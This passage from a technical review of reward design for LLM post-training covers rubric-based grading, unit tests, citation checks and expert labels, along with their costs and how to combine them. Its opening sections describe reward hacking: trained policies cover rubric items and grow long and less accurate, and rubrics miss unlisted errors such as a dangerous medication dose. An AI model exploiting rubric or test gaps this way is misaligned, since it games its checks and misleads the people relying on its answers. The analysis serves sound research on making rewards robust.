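None of the four chest-pain criteria concerns medication. A reply that met the three positive ones but also recommended a dangerous dose of aspirin would still score 17/17, even if the judge applied every criterion correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem in the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. When the panel of three models used the criteria, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When it compared the answers without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as before training.

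The likely reason is that these rubrics gave 90% of their weight to content that should be present, and only 9% to correctness or things to avoid. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than anticipating every way it could go wrong. Physicians may be better than models at anticipating errors. An automated system generated the criteria in this experiment, while HealthBench's physician-written criteria give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid.

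Adding more negative criteria may not be enough, though. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

The criteria-free comparison has its own bias towards the untrained model's shorter answers. Its judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down long answers that got several items wrong, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice.

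### Tests that resemble the training criteria

Most of the gains in these experiments appear on tests that also use rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to grade them. Lyu and colleagues chose their training judge, Qwen3-32B, because it agreed with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own judge, on 87.6% of verdicts. Yang and colleagues drew their 29 criteria from HealthBench and used other HealthBench conversations for their main test.

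A policy that learns to cover as many likely criteria as possible will do well on tests graded against such criteria, whether or not its answers are better overall. The medical policy that lost the comparison judged without criteria had improved on HealthBench from about 0.23 to 0.32. A higher HealthBench score therefore does not by itself show that physicians or patients would find the answers better.

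Other tests give some independent support. The 7% gain on GPQA Diamond cannot come from satisfying a rubric, because that test has an answer key. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system to find information and answer questions, using a rubric based on specialists' knowledge. Two judges that did not see the rubric also rated the system's answers higher, but they had a reference answer, which makes errors easier to spot.

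The most direct test would be for physicians to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models for this comparison, so their result may reflect the models' biases about length and style.

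## Costs, coverage and combining the labels

A physician's criteria serve for every answer to a prompt, whereas a comparison covers only two answers. To put such different checks on the same footing, divide the cost of building a check by the number of answers it grades, then add the cost of running it once:

$$\text{cost per label} = \frac{B}{n} + r$$

Here $B$ is the cost of building the check, $n$ is the number of answers it grades and $r$ is the cost of one run. The prices in the next table are invented. A test suite costs $500 to write and $0.01 to run. A citation check costs nothing to build, but an LLM judge reads each of the 30 claims in an answer twice, at $0.005 per reading. An expert charges $50 to compare two answers.

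| Check | Cost per label, 2,000 answers | 80 answers | 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | $0.26 | $6.26 | $500.01 |
| Citation check | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Expert comparison | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The test suite is by far the most expensive check if it grades one answer and the cheapest if it grades 2,000. It becomes cheaper than the expert after about ten answers and cheaper than the citation check after about 1,700. The number of answers graded per prompt in a single training run may be closer to the middle column. For example, the judge in the medical experiment by Rezaei and colleagues graded 80 answers to each prompt.

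### What tests and environments cost

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, collected prices from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments. Several said a task, including its grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000 and a replica of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000, but one replica can support hundreds of tasks. If the simple replica supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. These figures are the interviewees' recollections, and some of the interviewees sell environments.

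Research groups that publish their own spending are a more reliable source. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 45,320 environments for Python bug fixes at a cost of $891,000, or $19.66 each. Many of the tasks were unsolvable or too easy, so the researchers had an open model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times and kept those it solved once or twice. This filtering cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, which raised the total cost to about $163 per environment kept, about eight times the initial figure.

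The cost per label depends on these prices and on how many answers each task is used to grade. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a training run samples 64 answers per task and that developers use each task in five runs, which makes 320 answers. The table shows each building cost divided by 320 and leaves out the cost of running the check.

| Task | Building cost | Building cost per label |
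|---|---|---|
| Agent-built environment, before filtering | $19.66 | $0.06 |
| Agent-built environment, after filtering | $163 | $0.51 |
| Task at the prices Barber and Denain collected | $200–2,000 | $0.63–6.25 |
| GPQA Diamond question | about $600 | about $1.90 |

Generating an answer can cost as much as labelling it. Erdil and colleagues estimate the cost from the public price of xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025, $15 per million tokens, at which an agent's attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. They expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. Each attempt would then cost $7.50, and a task attempted 64 times would cost $480 in one run and $2,400 over five. They conclude that developers should pay more for good tasks, because a bad task wastes the computing time spent on it.

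The logic is sound, but the estimate comes from Mechanize, which builds such tasks and would benefit if developers paid more. A public price also overstates what a developer pays to run its own model, unless the developer could have sold that computing time to customers. Actual spending on agents has been nearer the lower figure. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one public leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. Fu and colleagues' filtering works out at roughly $2 to $3 per attempt. Both figures include the model's tokens, so they are only upper limits on the cost of running the tests.

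### What judges and experts cost

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports how much computing time an LLM judge used. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded two answers to each of 130,000 prompts. It scored every item on a prompt's checklist 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training a model on the results took about three hours on the same machine.

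Grading each answer takes about ten seconds of one processor's time, or about $0.007 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Scoring each item three times instead of 25 cut the time from 92 hours to 32, but the gains on complex instructions became less consistent.

The cost of these calls adds up during reinforcement learning. At the hypothetical price of $0.005 per call, grading Rezaei and colleagues' million or so medical answers would cost about $5,000, and the 1.6 million calls for their science prompts would cost about $8,000. Each call grades an answer against the whole rubric, so a separate call for each criterion would cost several times as much. Slow or failed calls also delay training.

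Epoch AI points out that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls fast, so any price quoted for a judge soon goes out of date. The comparison of citation judges showed that paying more doesn't guarantee better labels.

The time experts spend on labels is easier to establish than what they are paid. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, each pair of proposals in *TASTE*, which took an hour of work, would cost about $100, and each medical question in *ClinAlign*, which took 5.4 minutes, would cost about $9. These figures are not reliable estimates of current pay, which could differ a good deal between an AI researcher and a physician.

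### What each check can grade, and for how long

Even a cheap check only helps on tasks where it can run. For *Kimi-Dev* (2025), an automated process built working environments for 3,846 of about 6,380 software tasks, or 60%. Newer agents do better. In *EnvAgent* (2026), they built environments that ran for 67 to 91% of 54 scientific repositories, depending on the model, compared with 37 to 52% for two older methods. Tasks that are hard to install are left out of the training set, even if the developer cares about that kind of work.

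Environments can also stop working. When Fu and colleagues tried to reuse an earlier collection of 21,300 environments, about 12% could not run the reference fix on their machines. *SWE-World* (2026) describes such environments as brittle because every project has its own installation steps and dependencies.

A check may stop being useful for training even if it is still correct. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Several wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task with no successes may be impossible.

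The table compares the checks with an ordinary preference label. The last column is mostly an inference from how each check works.

| Label | Tasks it can grade | What it measures | Usual error | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's preference | Almost any | Relevance, clarity, tone and apparent quality | Favours length, confidence and citations | Until readers' expectations change |
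| Unit tests | Short programs with a clear specification | Output on the tested inputs | Accepts wrong code | As long as the specification |
| A project's tests | Changes to software that can be installed | Behaviour that the tests exercise | Rejects valid fixes and accepts some wrong ones | While the environment still runs |
| Reference and link lookup | Answers with citations | Whether the source exists and opens | Rejects real sources | Until the page moves |
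| Judge of citation support | Claims with a readable source | Whether the source supports the claim | Varies by judge, often too strict | While the source text is unchanged |
| Answer key | Questions with one short answer | The final answer | Wrong keys reject right answers | Until someone corrects the key |
| Expert criteria with an LLM judge | Prompts that have criteria | The points the criteria name | Accepts partial matches and misses unlisted errors | Until professional advice changes |
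| Expert comparison | Work in the expert's field | Overall merit, including taste | No fixed direction, as experts disagree | Until results show which was better |

General criteria can extend the labels in the seventh row to new prompts without more work by physicians. Repairing faulty tests makes the labels in the third row more accurate but doesn't expand the range of things the tests measure.

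### Using several labels in one model

*Tülu 3* used its labels in sequence, first for fine-tuning on sample answers, then for DPO and finally for RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order for its reasoning models but extends RLVR beyond mathematics and code. Its developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. This suggests that preference-style training can prepare a model to learn from checks, although the developers chose DPO pairs for a strong contrast between the answers, which may not reflect what people prefer.

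Newer recipes also combine labels within the reinforcement-learning stage, most simply by routing each prompt to the check that suits it. *ZGCM-1* (2026) scores mathematics answers as 1 or 0, programs by the fraction of tests they pass, and answers to general prompts by correctness or instruction-following criteria. Invalid or unfinished answers get no positive reward.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes similar methods at larger developers. According to the survey, DeepSeek-V4 handles tasks that are hard to verify with rubrics and a reward model that writes out its judgments, and GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence. The survey also notes that developers only partly document these practices.

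Routing doesn't help when one answer needs both kinds of label. The median function, for example, comes with an explanation that the tests ignore. Suppose $v$ is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and $s$ is a style score between 0 and 1. A weighted sum combines them as

$$R = wv + (1-w)s$$

where $w$ is the weight on the tests. An alternative is to require a pass first, so that a failing answer scores 0 whatever its style. The table compares the two functions, with invented style scores.

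| Answer | $v$ | $s$ | Sum, $w = 0.5$ | Sum, $w = 0.3$ | Pass required, $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Plain but right | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

With these style scores, the wrong answer wins whenever $w$ is below 0.375. Requiring a pass prevents this, but it makes false negatives more harmful, because a good answer that wrongly fails the tests also loses its credit for style. Sim and colleagues used a similar rule for citations, counting them only if the statement contained a correct answer.

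GRPO's normalization complicates both methods, as it does partial credit. If all eight answers pass, even small differences in style count in full. Four answers with a total reward of 0.65 and four with 0.66 would get advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if four had passed and four had failed. A small weight on style therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on easy prompts. (Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division.)

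For each item a program could test, the checklist study averaged the program's result with the judge's score. It then added up the item scores, weighted by importance. Each kind of score can offset errors in the other. In one example, a program gave full marks to a garbled translation into Spanish, but the judge gave it 0. On FollowBench, a test of complex instructions, the model trained with both kinds of score satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge. But when training started from a model without instruction tuning, leaving out the programs raised the result from 51.7% to 55.3%.

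*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that combining a rubric, an overall score and a program gave the strongest and most stable training. It measured this on IFEval, which tests instructions that programs can check and is therefore well suited to showing a benefit from the program.

### Comparisons with preference-only training

The checklist study also compared its labels with preferences from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from a plain judge. The judge was the same Qwen model that applied the checklists, but without a checklist. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the same prompts and changed only how it chose the better answer in each pair.

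| Source of labels | IFEval, strict (%) | FollowBench, all constraints met (%) | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

Training with the reward models raised the scores AlpacaEval's judge gave to general answers, but made the policy worse at following precise instructions. Training with the checklists avoided that loss and improved the FollowBench score by almost four points, but gained less on AlpacaEval. Since a language model wrote the checklists and did most of the grading, the result is stronger evidence for using specific criteria than for checking answers with a program.

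Skywork was also much better than the checklists at predicting which answer was preferred on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 98.1% on the reasoning pairs to the checklists' 88.5%. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was again a poor guide to training results.

For open-ended prompts, checking answers against a reference can also work better than using preferences. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 open-ended ones. A rule-based check always scored the mathematics answers. When a reward based on reference answers scored the open-ended ones, the model averaged 30.7 on open-ended tests and 51.9 on mathematics, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 when a reward model scored them. Unlike a reward model, the method needs a good reference for every prompt.

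### Whether gains carry over to tasks without a check

Training on one checkable task often improves others. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on GLM-4.7's successful bug fixes. The larger model's score rose from 60.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and from 20.3% to 25.0% on the science test SciBench. However, on these tests they compared the trained models only with the base models, so part of the gain may come from imitating GLM-4.7's attempts rather than from selecting the ones that passed.

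*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether such training also improves conversation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward. A verifier compared mathematics answers with a key. A reward model scored chat answers and, in some runs, mathematics answers too, without seeing the key. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge answers to general requests.

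| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half each, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
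| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation, raising the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, but chat training reached 79.4. More checkable data does not seem to close the gap, since General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 65.0.

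More surprisingly, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as training with the verifier did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself give higher scores to good reasoning. Another possibility is that much of the training brings out abilities the base model already had. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, which is hard to explain as new knowledge of programming. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4.

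The policy trained with the verifier still did better on the hardest problems. It scored 14.3% on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, compared with 11.7% after chat training, and 61.1% on MBPP, compared with 56.4%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, and none of the tasks involved an agent working over many turns. A verifier might matter more in longer training on harder problems, where the policy has to learn something new and a reward model has more time to go wrong.

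The conversation tests also give the reward model some advantage, because it learned from preferences and the tests score answers by a language model's preferences. The ranking held when Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting, and when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, but nobody checked whether the preferred answers were more accurate. The results therefore show that training with a verifier misses much of what judges like, but they don't show that the resulting answers are less useful.

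Mixing the prompts kept most of both gains. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a similar result when it alternated batches of chat and mathematics. The mixture came close to mathematics-only training on MATH-500 and was slightly worse at conversation than chat-only training.

In Yin and colleagues' mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. Part of that loss may come from how the rewards were scaled. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's 1 or 0, and did not test other values. Training in sequence, with the verifier first, gave the best mathematics score in the table, but those runs had twice as much training as the others, so the order may not be the reason.
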